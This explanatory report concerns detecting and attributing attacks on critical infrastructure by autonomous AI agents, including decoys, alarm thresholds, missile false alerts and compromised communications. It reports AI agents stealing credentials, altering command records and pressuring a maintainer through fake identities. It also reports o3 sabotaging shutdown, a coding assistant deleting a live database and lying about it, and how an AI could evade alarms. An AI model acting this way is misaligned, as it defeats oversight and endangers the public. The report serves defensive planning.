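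In another of these trials, an AI agent with a legitimate job and a working password still tried the decoy, and the system cut it off. The usual assumption that only intruders touch decoys may not hold at a utility that uses its own AI agents.

Decoys still work on stronger models, at least for now. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026) summarises a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton, of the security company Horizon3.ai, that compared 10,962 decisions by 21 AI models with the choices of 47 professional human testers. The decoys deceived the models, though for different reasons than they deceive people. The study looked at individual decisions, however, and an agent has more chances to notice something odd during a long attack. Pasquini and colleagues mention one hacking agent that recognised 97 per cent of common decoys when its prompt listed the clues and 19 per cent when it did not.

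### Following the computers and the money

An AI acting alone has to pay for or steal its own computers and replace them if somebody shuts them down. Researchers call a system that could keep this up through weeks of attacks a *highly autonomous cyber-capable agent*. An AI working for a state doesn't have to do this, because the state can provide the servers. Evidence that an AI is struggling to obtain computing power would therefore be a better sign that nobody is directing it than anything it does inside a victim's network.

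Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose placing decoys around the things an AI acting alone would need, including clusters of AI chips, cloud passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. They call the idea speculative but think it could provide one of the few early warnings available. Officials would be most likely to confuse such an AI with ordinary criminals, who steal the same things.

Bollinger and colleagues favour watching for connections to the companies that run AI models. An agent that uses a leading model hosted by one of these companies has to contact the company for every step of its reasoning, and only a few large cloud companies host such models. A water utility's pump controller has no legitimate reason to contact one. The check does not help when the agent carries its own model or runs it on stolen machines. It also becomes less useful once the utility has an approved AI that makes the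 same connections all day.

Investigators can sometimes trace a payment or an account to a person, which proves that somebody directed the attack. If they find no such link, they can become gradually more confident that the AI acted alone, but they cannot prove it, because a competent intelligence agency would also leave no link to find.

A state would also have a reason to fake the evidence. In the RAND exercise, blaming a rogue AI changed the preferred American policy towards China from confrontation to cooperation. A government that wanted to attack a power grid without suffering retaliation could make its AI agents behave erratically, steal a little computing power and ignore all messages. None of the studies above tested whether investigators would detect this deception.

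### How long a fault can look like an attack

At about 12:30 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire power supply. The collapse took about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. People suspected a cyberattack within hours.

| Date | Official finding or step | Time since the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2025 | Spain's grid operator reports no sign of an intrusion in its control systems; a judge opens an inquiry into possible computer sabotage | 1 day |
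| 17 June 2025 | The Spanish government reports that it found no evidence of a cyberattack | 7 weeks |
| October 2025 | European experts publish a factual report | 5 months |
| 20 March 2026 | The same experts publish their final report on the causes | 11 months |

In its final report, a 49-member panel convened by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, blamed many interacting factors, including oscillations, poor voltage control and the rapid disconnection of generators in Spain. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) write that the final report confirmed the panel's October findings. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) notes that the search for root causes began only after the factual report was complete.

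The grid operator's denial after one day turned out to be right, but it could not settle the matter because the operator could speak only for its own control room. An intruder might have come in through any of the many companies that generate power. Investigators have to examine all of those companies' records to rule out an attack, and engineers explaining a fault have to reconstruct events that lasted seconds. Seven weeks is quick for that work, and in this case nobody was deleting the evidence.

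Attacks are also mistaken for faults. The operator of the smaller Polish heat and power plant that lost its turbine in December 2025 at first blamed its contractors for what was actually an attack. Officials should not give much weight to a first-day report of either a fault or a cyberattack.

### Does attribution have to come before a response?

Most of the evidence suggests that attribution is not central to stopping an attack, although the RAND players, who thought it was central, were probably right about foreign policy. Hugging Face locked out its intruders a week before it learned whose they were. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, without waiting for its investigation to end. According to Digital Substation, power was back in Portugal after 12 hours and in Spain after 16, before anyone knew why it had failed. One expert interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues said that security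 staff do not record whether an attack involves AI, because it makes no difference to stopping it.

Software can respond faster still. In a cloud test by Ghifiardi, an attacker with a valid password logged in to a decoy and lost access to the real system within 303 milliseconds, while all 100 requests from another user went through. This was a single test on a toy system, but the response required no information about the attacker except which machine it was using.

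The argument fails when a response that suits an attack would be wrong for a fault. If an operator suspects an intruder and cuts off the control network, but the real problem is unstable voltage, she loses the readings and remote controls she needs to steady the grid. The players' "no-regret" steps can also do harm, since isolating a healthy data centre could stop a hospital or utility that depends on it from working. Ghifiardi's system limited this kind of damage by blocking a suspect for only 15 minutes at a time.

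So people need different amounts of attribution for different decisions.

| Decision | What people need to know first |
|---|---|
| Block one account or machine for a few minutes | That it is behaving suspiciously |
| Cut off a control network | That the cause is an intruder and not a fault |
| Ask an AI company to stop its agents | Which model they use, or whose computers they run on |
| Isolate a data centre | That the AI is running there, and what else depends on it |
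| Retaliate against a state | That the state directed the attack |

Better detection of AI agents could help most with the third row. If Hugging Face had known on 11 July 2026 that its intruders came from OpenAI, one phone call might have ended the attack. Fingerprinting by writing style would have been difficult, because most of the agents ran on unreleased models that no outsider had samples of. But a small share ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available, and a good decoy might have identified those. That would have been a reason to call OpenAI, though not proof that the company was responsible, since any of its customers could have been using the same model.

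Before retaliating, officials need the most complete answer about who or what was responsible, and that answer takes the longest to get. They can take all the other steps while they wait, provided they can still reach one another over communications they trust. The harder part may be resisting political pressure to act. With 26 people dead and more attacks possible, the RAND players wanted to act more aggressively because they were unsure, and a real government might have to withstand that pressure for weeks.

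## How much evidence should trigger an alarm?

Officials who must act before they know who is responsible can decide in advance what evidence would justify each step. Intelligence agencies have done this since the early Cold War with a method called *indications and warning*. The indicators of a conventional war might include a country calling up reserves or setting up field hospitals near a border, and the warning gets stronger as more indicators appear.

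Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, adapted the method to AI in February 2026 and chose seven indicators. The last column of the table is an interpretation of the July 2026 incidents at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, and does not come from their paper.

| Indicator | What the AI does | Seen in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursues a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate | Partly: agents tried to get past automated checks, but rarely hid from people |
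| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable people or weak oversight | Yes: fake identities pressed a maintainer to accept code |
| Deception | Makes people believe something false | Yes: agents altered records of their commands |
| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | No clear case |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access, tools or help it was not given | Yes: stolen credentials and administrator rights |
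| Goal misgeneralisation | Skilfully pursues a goal that worked in training but is not what people intended | Probably: agents sought credit for tasks they had not solved |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becomes less safe through use and retraining | Possibly: one model trained while agents were using the message board |

### What moves a case up a level

The same paper sets out warning levels from 0 to 5, modelled on systems such as Britain's terrorism threat levels.

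| Level | What it takes to get there |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in working products, or several research findings pointing to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Similar incidents in different products or uses; two or more indicators together; growing frequency or sophistication |
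| 4, severe | Widespread incidents in working products; three or more indicators in one case; deliberate concealment; measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Containment and correction fail, with harm on a large scale |

A case moves to a higher level when the behaviour occurs outside the laboratory, when it recurs, when several indicators appear together, and when someone gets hurt. Damage cascading through critical infrastructure appears only at level 5, so a government that waited for it would get no warning. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues caution that by level 4 such systems may already be deployed at scale, and that there may be too little time left to respond.

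Specialists disagree about whether the earlier levels would be visible. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners, who were divided over whether anyone would notice a loss of control before it mattered. They named speed of response as the biggest gap in defences against AI threats.

The think tank takes no position on the current level, so placing the 2026 incidents is a matter of judgement. Level 3 seems the best fit. The incidents combined several indicators, and METR has documented dozens of others across the major AI companies. They also involved concealment and real harm, which belong to level 4, but most of the agents were running in tests with some safeguards off, so the incidents don't show widespread trouble in working products. The case for level 1, that these were controlled evaluations,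 is weak because Hugging Face's servers were not part of any test.

It is unclear whether a case must meet all the conditions for level 4 or only one. In 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database, created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the loss, and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count three indicators in this case. If three were enough, the world would have reached level 4 that year because of an incident they describe as isolated and quickly contained.

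### Nearly every alarm would be false

A warning level describes AI in general, but a duty officer looking at an alarm from one waterworks needs to know how likely that alarm is to be real. That depends mostly on how many false alarms there are.

Suppose a country monitors 10,000 sites, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm on any given day. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the examples that follow.) That makes 10 false alarms a day. Suppose also that a real AI campaign against infrastructure begins once in ten years and trips one alarm. Ten years contain about 3,652 days, so the chance that a given alarm is the real one is

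$$P(\text{real}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{1}{1+10\times 3652}\approx\frac{1}{37{,}000}$$

Nearly all of the alarms are false because quiet days far outnumber attacks, even though the manufacturer could truthfully say that its alarm stays silent on 99.9 per cent of quiet days. Nobody knows the true rate of attacks, since none of this kind has happened, but the conclusion holds even if the estimated rate is far off. If a campaign began every year, only about one alarm in 3,700 would be real.

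An obvious improvement is to wait for several alarms close together. With 10 a day, the average number in one clock hour is $\lambda = 10/24 \approx 0.42$. If the alarms are independent, meaning that one does not make another more likely, the chance of three or more in the same hour is

$$P(N\ge 3)=1-e^{-\lambda}\left(1+\lambda+\frac{\lambda^{2}}{2}\right)\approx 0.0089$$

A day has 24 hours, so three alarms would occur in the same hour by accident about once every five days. The next table gives the same calculation for larger clusters. For the last column, we assume that the one real campaign in ten years would trip at least that many alarms in an hour.

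| Alarms in one clock hour | How often by chance | Chance that the cluster is real |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | Every 5 days | 1 in 780 |
| 4 or more | Every 46 days | 1 in 80 |
| 5 or more | Every 18 months | 13 per cent |
| 6 or more | Every 22 years | 69 per cent |

Requiring six alarms would eliminate almost all false clusters, but it would miss any campaign that set off only five. An AI could also avoid producing a cluster by breaking into only one site a day.

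News from elsewhere can change the odds of a campaign without any new alarm. If a developer reported that an agent had escaped with utility passwords, officials might put the chance of a campaign in the following week at 10 per cent. The sites would still produce about 70 false alarms that week, but each alarm would now have about a 1 in 700 chance of being real. Warning levels and reports from AI companies are best used to help utilities decide when to take an ordinary alarm more seriously.

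### Different kinds of evidence, and one fault in many places

Agreement between different kinds of alarm is worth much more than repetition of one kind. Suppose each site also has a check on whether its readings obey the laws of physics, with its own 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm each day. If the two systems fail independently, both will give a false alarm at the same site on the same day only once in 100 days across the whole country:

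$$10{,}000\times 0.001\times 0.001=0.01\text{ per day}$$

There would be about 37 such coincidences in ten years, so if one real campaign also set off both alarms, about 1 in 38 matching pairs would be real. If there were also a third source with the same false-alarm rate, such as a cloud company reporting that a suspicious account has been contacting that site, all three would coincide by accident about once in 270 years. A matching set would then have a 96 per cent chance of being real. By comparison, three alarms of one kind, scattered across the country in one hour, had a 1 in 780 chance of being real.

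This calculation fails badly if the alarms share a cause. Suppose that once a year a faulty update to a popular monitoring product sets off alarms at 300 sites within an hour. The formula above assumes that alarms are independent, which makes 300 in an hour practically impossible by chance, so it would put the probability of an attack near 1. But there would be ten such faults for each real campaign, so even if a campaign set off just as many alarms, the probability that one was responsible would be only 1 in 11.

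More alarms from the same product would not help, since a fault in that product could cause 3,000 as easily as 300. Investigators would learn more from one alarm raised by another company's product on a different computer than from another hundred raised by the first. They should also check whether all the sites installed an update that morning. A shared update wouldn't prove that the alarms are false, because an attacker might have used it to get in.

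### How sure is sure enough?

The evidence needed for a step depends on what could go wrong if people take it and what could go wrong if they wait. Let $p$ be the probability that an attack is real, $C$ the cost of acting when there is no attack, and $W$ the extra harm from waiting when there is one. Acting is the better choice when the expected harm from waiting is larger than the expected cost of a mistake:

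$$pW>(1-p)C,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{C}{C+W}$$

A step with minor downsides that could prevent a lot of harm requires little evidence. The evidence required approaches certainty when a mistaken response would do far more damage than waiting.

| Step | Cost if mistaken | Harm averted if right | Threshold | Evidence above that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock one account for an hour | $500 | $50 million | 1 in 100,000 | A single alarm (1 in 37,000) |
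| Cut one site's control network off | $200,000 | $50 million | 1 in 250 | Two different kinds of alarm (1 in 38) |
| Shut down a region's data centres | $5 billion | $20 billion | 1 in 5 | Three different kinds of alarm (96 per cent) |

Locking an account can be worth the cost even when the alarm is almost certainly false. Doing it 10 times a day for ten years would cost about $18 million, but would save $50 million the one time the alarm was real. A 1 in 37,000 chance that an alarm is real does not, however, justify interfering with the data centres.

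The loss from waiting also changes over time. If a phone call could settle the question in ten minutes and the harm were hours away, $W$ would be close to zero, and even a fairly strong suspicion would not yet justify the drastic step. If the harm were only ten minutes away, the same suspicion might be enough.

People who insist on certainty have in effect set the threshold at 100 per cent. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, argues that military planners make this mistake when they build plans around an unmistakable warning. Before the war of October 1973, Israel expected Egypt's preparations to give it 48 hours of clear notice. It had planned to call up part of its reserves at least two days before a war, but did so only on the morning of the attack. Copple recommends basing plans on ambiguous warnings instead. The formula supports this advice for steps with minor drawbacks,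 but it doesn't support acting on every ambiguous sign, because the larger steps have real drawbacks too.

Each false alarm probably does more than $500 of harm, because staff who have been locked out 30 times for nothing start to look for ways around the alarm. An attacker could also learn the rule and exploit it. If two alarms cut off a control network, an AI trying to stop operators from seeing the state of the grid would need to set off only two alarms. This is a good reason to limit automatic responses to steps that would do little damage even if an attacker triggered them.

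### False missile warnings

During the Cold War, American officers had to sort alarms of this kind every day. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted how many alarms reached each stage of review between January 1979 and June 1980.

| Response | Number in 18 months |
|---|---|
| Routine conference among command posts | 3,703 |
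| Conference about a possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment conference, with senior commanders | 4 |
| Missile attack conference, with the president | 0 |

Nearly seven routine conferences took place each day, and each further step brought in more senior people. The system also combined two kinds of evidence: satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor, while radars tracked the missile itself. Something hot or bright that set off a false alarm from a satellite would not normally set one off from a radar.

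On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian warning command, showed a huge Soviet attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) traces the false alarm to software that simulated an attack for a test and somehow got onto the live displays. Wright's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) points out that it did not look like a local fault, because the attack appeared at several command posts at once. But NORAD's computers fed all the screens, so the screens together provided only one source of evidence.

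Ten fighters took off, as did the president's command plane for nuclear war, without the president aboard. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), satellite data failed to confirm the attack six minutes after the warning. But according to a National Security Archive summary, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the cross-check may not have worked as smoothly as is usually claimed.

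During one false alarm in this period, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute away from phoning the president when his assistant called to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the assistant's call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980.

The cross-check worked on 3 June 1980. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, saw 2 missiles and then 200, while other command posts at first saw none. The sensors had detected nothing, and the officers recognised fairly quickly that the data were false.

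Even so, bomber crews received orders within two minutes to start their engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Carter, explains that crews did this even when the data were known to be ambiguous, because bombers on the ground would be easy targets. Starting an engine uses some fuel, and a crew can switch it off. Nobody ordered a bomber to take off, and the crews stood down after about half an hour.

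After a second false alarm three days later, NORAD changed the format of its test message so that a fault could less easily turn it into an attack warning. A utility that sends regular test signals through its alarm system should do the same. Strategic Air Command also told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. The Department of Defense set up permanent voice lines for identifying false displays. It worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

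In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite falsely reported one American missile launch, then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the cause was probably sunlight reflecting off high clouds near a missile base in Montana. If so, all five reports had the same cause, and together they were hardly stronger evidence of an attack than the first alone.

The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles, he distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and several levels of command above him would also have had to assess the alarm. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that watched the same missile fields from a different angle, so that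 reflections could not blind both views at once.

According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks officials were too reassured by these cases. A false alarm that coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis could have escalated much further. A test launch would have been especially dangerous because the independent sensors might have seemed to confirm the false alarm.

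### Where the comparison with missiles fails

In 1980, an empty radar screen was strong evidence that there was no attack, because a missile cannot change what a radar reports. An AI inside a utility might be able to falsify sensor data, so a normal pressure reading is weaker evidence of safety.

A missile warning could also be confirmed or ruled out within about 30 minutes, the time an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. But an unexplained login may still be unexplained months later, as the long Volt Typhoon intrusions showed. Officials would have many unresolved alarms at once, and could not dismiss one just because it led to nothing in the first week.

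The Soviet Union regularly tested missiles, so NORAD's staff could practise on real launches and knew what one looked like. One command could also compare nearly all the evidence. Utilities have no real AI attacks to practise on. The evidence of an attack would also be spread over thousands of companies, so a formula for combining alarms is of little use unless somebody collects the alarms.

In the missile cases, the drastic step was nuclear retaliation, which nobody could undo. Disconnecting a control network or a data centre by mistake can be very expensive and may kill people, but operators can usually reconnect it. Officials can therefore reasonably act on weaker evidence than a president would have needed to retaliate.

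### Would laboratory behaviour predict an attack on infrastructure?

All this assumes that analysts are watching for the right things. Most of the 11 examples Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give come from laboratories or other research. In one, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. In another, a program that had learned to collect a coin at the right-hand end of a video game kept running to the right after researchers moved the coin. These behaviors are very different from opening circuit breakers, and none of the seven indicators mentions control equipment.

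Israel's experience in 1973 shows what can happen when a list of warning signs is wrong. Copple describes an informal checklist, known as "the Concept", under which Egypt would not go to war without long-range air power and enough Scud missiles, so Israeli intelligence watched Egypt's airfields. But Egypt had decided to begin by crossing the Suez Canal with ground forces, and had held exercises near the canal every year until the troop movements looked normal. Similarly, an AI might attack without first resisting shutdown or lying to its developer, because it might not need to do either.

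The indicators have some support from outside the laboratory, since several appeared on the live internet in July 2026, in activity against organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. Unauthorised resource acquisition also has a logical basis that most of the other indicators lack. Egypt could choose between air power and ground forces, but an AI with no role at a utility must first obtain access, whatever its motive and however it behaved in tests.

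The working group also accepts part of the objection. It warns that testing a model at fixed points will not be enough for future systems, and calls for continuous monitoring after release, which would let analysts revise the list as they learn what happens in real use.

This defends one indicator well but the other six less well. Goal misgeneralisation and drift are reasons to distrust a model, but they give little idea of when or where it might do harm. The paper does not estimate how often a model that shows an indicator in a test goes on to cause trouble elsewhere, so analysts cannot yet convert a laboratory result into a probability to compare with the thresholds above. An AI that a utility has already given a password need not acquire anything, so the utility would need to add its own indicators, such as commands that together exceed a safe limit or attempts by the AI to change how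 its actions are recorded.

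## What happens when the communications network itself is compromised?

Utilities, AI companies and governments can pool their evidence only if their messages get through and the recipients have reason to trust them. Planners easily overlook this. In all four runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, players who had learned that a rogue AI was loose wanted to coordinate on a large scale with companies, foreign governments and civil society. Smith and colleagues report that players in only one run pointed out that such an AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, making ordinary communication unreliable.

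The players were reacting to a story in which the AI had already spread worldwide, so their remark isn't evidence that a real AI could do this. It is still sensible to plan for. In *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, Andrew Faulhaber of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, also expects degraded digital communications if an AI-enabled attack hits several sectors at once.

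An intruder in a communications network can do three kinds of harm.

| What the intruder does | Damage to detection | Damage to response |
|---|---|---|
| Reads messages | It learns which of its actions set off an alarm, and stops doing them | It learns the plan before people carry it out |
| Forges messages | False readings hide a change, or a fake all-clear ends an investigation | People obey a false order or doubt a real one |
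| Stops messages | Readings and alerts never reach the control room | Teams lose contact and act at different times, or don't act |

Sensor readings and security alerts often travel over the same commercial networks as phone calls, so a single intrusion can damage both detection and response. An AI with copies in many places would also need those networks, so it would have a reason to leave them running and selectively read or forge messages. A working phone is therefore only weak evidence that the network is secure.

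### An intruder who reads the messages

The best-known case is the breach of American telecommunications networks by Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese state. According to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026), the group broke into at least nine major telecommunications and broadband companies, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, and targeted the phones of leading politicians. In November 2024, the FBI and CISA said in a joint statement that the intruders had stolen customers' call records and the private communications of a limited number of people, most of them in government or politics. They had also copied information that law enforcement agencies had requested under court orders. An intruder who can see such requests may be able to work out whom investigators suspect.

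American officials began investigating the Salt Typhoon hack of phone networks in late spring 2024. In December they confirmed that the intruders still had access and that nobody knew the full extent of the break-in (Axios, *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks*, 2024). A year later, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was still getting conflicting assessments from the intelligence agencies, and he told reporters he believed the group was still inside (Washington Examiner, *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack 'still inside' government*, 2025). Outsiders can't tell which agency is right, and in an emergency officials might also have to decide whether to use the phone network without knowing if the hackers are still in it.

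The group did not need exceptional skill. In August 2025, American agencies and their partners in 12 other countries published *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory on hackers whose activity partly overlaps with Salt Typhoon's. They had been operating since at least 2021 and had considerable success with publicly known flaws, and the agencies had not seen them use any previously unknown ones. A report that CISA commissioned in 2022 had warned that the national networks "can be readily compromised from anywhere in the world". According to Gallagher, CISA kept the report from the public for four years.

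Senator Ron Wyden says that publishing it promptly would have let Congress require better security in time to prevent the hacks. That may be too hopeful, because one of the weaknesses it described was in SS7, an old protocol that phone companies use to route calls, and two former officials told Gallagher that Salt Typhoon did not get in through SS7. Known weaknesses can also remain after a hack becomes public. In November 2025, the Federal Communications Commission rescinded rules it had adopted after the hack, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks* (2026).

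Reading messages also helps an intruder avoid removal. NSA, CISA and FBI warn that the hackers often broke into mail servers or administrators' accounts to look for signs that they had been detected. A partial response could alert them, and a response on one network could lead them to hide better on others. The agencies therefore suggest that, where possible, defenders identify everything the intruders can reach before removing them from all of it at once.

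This advice conflicts with the case for taking minor precautions early, because locking even one suspicious account may alert the intruder. An extra week of quiet investigation does little harm and may well be worthwhile if the intruders are spies who have been listening for years, but it would use up all the warning time if the intruder were an AI that could open circuit breakers within hours. The defenders would have to decide whether to wait without knowing which kind of intruder they faced, and I doubt any general rule settles that question.

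### Orders in a familiar voice

In May 2025, the FBI warned that people had been impersonating senior US officials in texts and AI-generated voice messages since April. By December, it had traced such activity back to 2023, more than a year before the first warning (*Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign*, 2025).

In mid-June 2025, an impostor opened an account in the name of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, on the encrypted messaging app Signal and contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. At least two received voicemails, according to a diplomatic cable quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. The State Department sent the cable on 3 July, more than two weeks after the account appeared.

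Criminals have since used forged voices to get much larger organisations to act. In a fraud reported in September 2026, criminals used a fake WhatsApp identity and a clone of a lawyer's voice to help persuade the bank Fideuram to transfer $108 million, about €36 million of which was still missing (IBTimes UK, *Scammers Posed as a Bank CEO and Cloned a Lawyer's Voice*, 2026). A fake prime minister of Singapore on a Zoom call helped to take US$3.8 million from a victim (Beltran, *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?*, 2026). The research company Gartner found that AI deepfake attacks had hit 41 per cent of chief information security officers in the previous year (Kobie, *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls*, 2026).

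None of these impostors appears to have controlled a phone network, so forging an order is easier than intercepting one. The FBI notes that AI fakes are often hard to identify, and advises people to find the supposed caller's number independently and call back. That works against an ordinary fraudster, but an intruder inside the phone company might be able to redirect the return call. The FBI also suggests using a secret word, which works only if nobody has ever sent the word over the compromised network.

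The most damaging forgery might be a mundane one. Suppose an engineer at a waterworks notices a strange login, and a caller who sounds exactly like the regional security chief tells her that a contractor is running a test. She will probably close the case. Staff at the Polish plant blamed their contractors even though nobody had lied to them.

Forgery also slows down operators who never receive a forged message, because once they know that voices can be faked, they have to check real orders too. If a utility has 15 minutes to respond and needs 14, it can't spend five minutes confirming who is on the phone.

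### Losing contact in Ukraine and Germany

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. Robert Lee, Michael Assante and Tim Conway reconstructed the attack in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). Months earlier, the attackers had used malicious emails to get into the companies' office networks and had stolen passwords for the control systems. On the afternoon of the attack, they logged in and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. At one company, an operator watched the cursor move across his screen and could not regain control of it.

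The attackers then made the blackout harder to see and repair. They damaged the devices that carried commands from the control rooms to the substations, so operators could not close breakers remotely even from a working computer. They erased files on the companies' computers and interfered with the backup power at control centres. They also flooded call centres with bogus calls, so customers struggled to report that their lights were out.

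A distributor often relies on customers' calls to find out where power has failed, because many of its smaller lines have no sensors. By flooding the call centres, the attackers blocked a source of evidence that did not depend on the control system. They attacked both on the same afternoon, so officials who rely on public reports as a backup should not assume that a technically separate channel will still work when the control system is compromised.

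Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and power was back within one to six hours. Some breakers still could not receive remote commands more than two months later. The companies restored power quickly because they had people who knew how to run the grid manually and equipment that allowed it.

In the second case, the victims were mostly bystanders. On 24 February 2022, shortly before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's armed forces used the network, but so did customers across Europe. One of them, the German wind turbine manufacturer Enercon, lost remote monitoring and control of about 5,800 turbines in Germany and elsewhere in central Europe. Their combined capacity was 11 gigawatts, roughly that of 11 large nuclear reactors.

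The turbines kept running automatically and nobody lost power. But Enercon's staff could no longer see or correct faults remotely, and it took weeks to reconnect most of the turbines. If someone had tampered with the turbines during that period, Enercon would have been much less likely to notice.

According to Viasat's own account, the attackers had broken into the part of the network used to manage customers' modems and sent them valid management commands, which overwrote part of their memory. The modems obeyed because the commands came from the right place. This was a forgery that led to a loss of contact, and an AI with control of a network's management system could presumably do the same. (Viasat also appears among Salt Typhoon's victims in SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026), but that was a different intrusion.)

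Defenders can also cut communications. In 2024, after months of searching for suspicious activity, T-Mobile's security chief and three colleagues expelled intruders by physically cutting the cable of a compromised system at a data centre in Washington state. The Record reported that the company had also disconnected from another provider's network, and said it would not reconnect until it was highly confident in that network's security. Disconnecting was a sensible precaution for one company, but if every carrier did it during an emergency, together they might damage communications more than the intruder had. Jamming, which drowns a radio signal in noise, can also stop messages without anyone entering a network.

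### Why two control centres can never be certain that they agree

Even when some messages get through, people may not be able to coordinate with certainty. Eralp Akkoyunlu, Kattamuri Ekanadham and Richard Huber described the problem in 1975, and the computer scientist Jim Gray later retold it as a story about two generals who must attack at the same time.

Suppose two control centres, East and West, run neighbouring parts of one grid. They want to disconnect the power line between them, which is carrying 500 megawatts from East to West. East has to cut 500 megawatts of generation at 14:00, and West has to disconnect 500 megawatts of demand at the same moment. The grid will have too little power if only East acts, and too much if only West does. The centres coordinate over a communications link that sometimes loses a message without alerting either of them.

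East sends the plan but doesn't know whether West received it, so it waits for a confirmation. West sends one but doesn't know whether it arrived, and East might not act without it. West therefore wants a confirmation of the confirmation, and so on.

Sending more messages can't guarantee that two parties will agree on what to do if any message might be lost. Suppose some exchange did guarantee agreement, and take the shortest one that does. Its last message might not arrive, and the sender can't tell whether it did, so the sender must act the same way in both cases. The receiver must then also act the same way without the message, or the two could end up doing different things. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and dropping it leaves a shorter exchange that works just as well, which contradicts the assumption.

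In everyday use this is a small problem, because near-certainty is good enough. If each message independently has a 10 per cent chance of getting lost and East sends the plan five times, the chance that West misses every copy is

$$0.1^5 = 0.00001$$

or 1 in 100,000. The calculation depends on the losses being accidental. An intruder who controls the only line can discard all five copies as easily as one. It could also deliver the plan and discard every confirmation, leaving West ready to act and East unsure. Repetition helps against noise, but against an opponent the centres need a second channel that it doesn't control.

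The centres can also choose plans that do less damage if one side fails to act. For example, they could move 50 megawatts at a time, so that a lost message causes only a small imbalance. Generators can also coordinate to some extent without messages, because the grid's frequency rises when there is too much power and falls when there is too little, and they can measure this locally and adjust. An intruder in the phone network can't hide the frequency from them, though one inside a generator's controls might.

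### Three control centres, one of them compromised

The previous problem assumed that both centres were honest. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport studied the opposite problem, in which every message arrives and the receiver knows who sent it, but some participants may lie.

Suppose three centres, North, East and West, have to decide together whether to disconnect from the wider grid. North gives the order, and East and West compare what it told them. One of the three is under an AI's control, and nobody knows which. The procedure must ensure that all honest centres do the same thing and that, if North is honest, they follow its order.

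| Which centre is compromised | North tells East | North tells West | West tells East that North said |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | Disconnect | Disconnect | Stay connected |
| North | Disconnect | Stay connected | Stay connected |

In both rows, East hears North say to disconnect and West say that North said to stay. When West is the liar, East has to disconnect, because North is honest. East can't tell the two cases apart, so it must also disconnect when North is the liar. By the same reasoning, West must stay connected when North is the liar, because it has heard an order to stay and can't rule out that East is lying about having heard something else. So East disconnects and West stays connected, even though both are honest.

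No cleverer exchange of unsigned messages gets round this. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved that agreement despite $f$ dishonest participants requires

$$n \ge 3f+1$$

participants in total. One compromised centre therefore requires four centres, and two require seven.

A fourth centre, South, solves the problem by allowing a majority vote. East, West and South each tell the others what order they received from North. If West lies, East still has two votes for disconnecting, one from North and one from South. If North lies by sending different orders, the three honest centres all get the same list and so reach the same majority.

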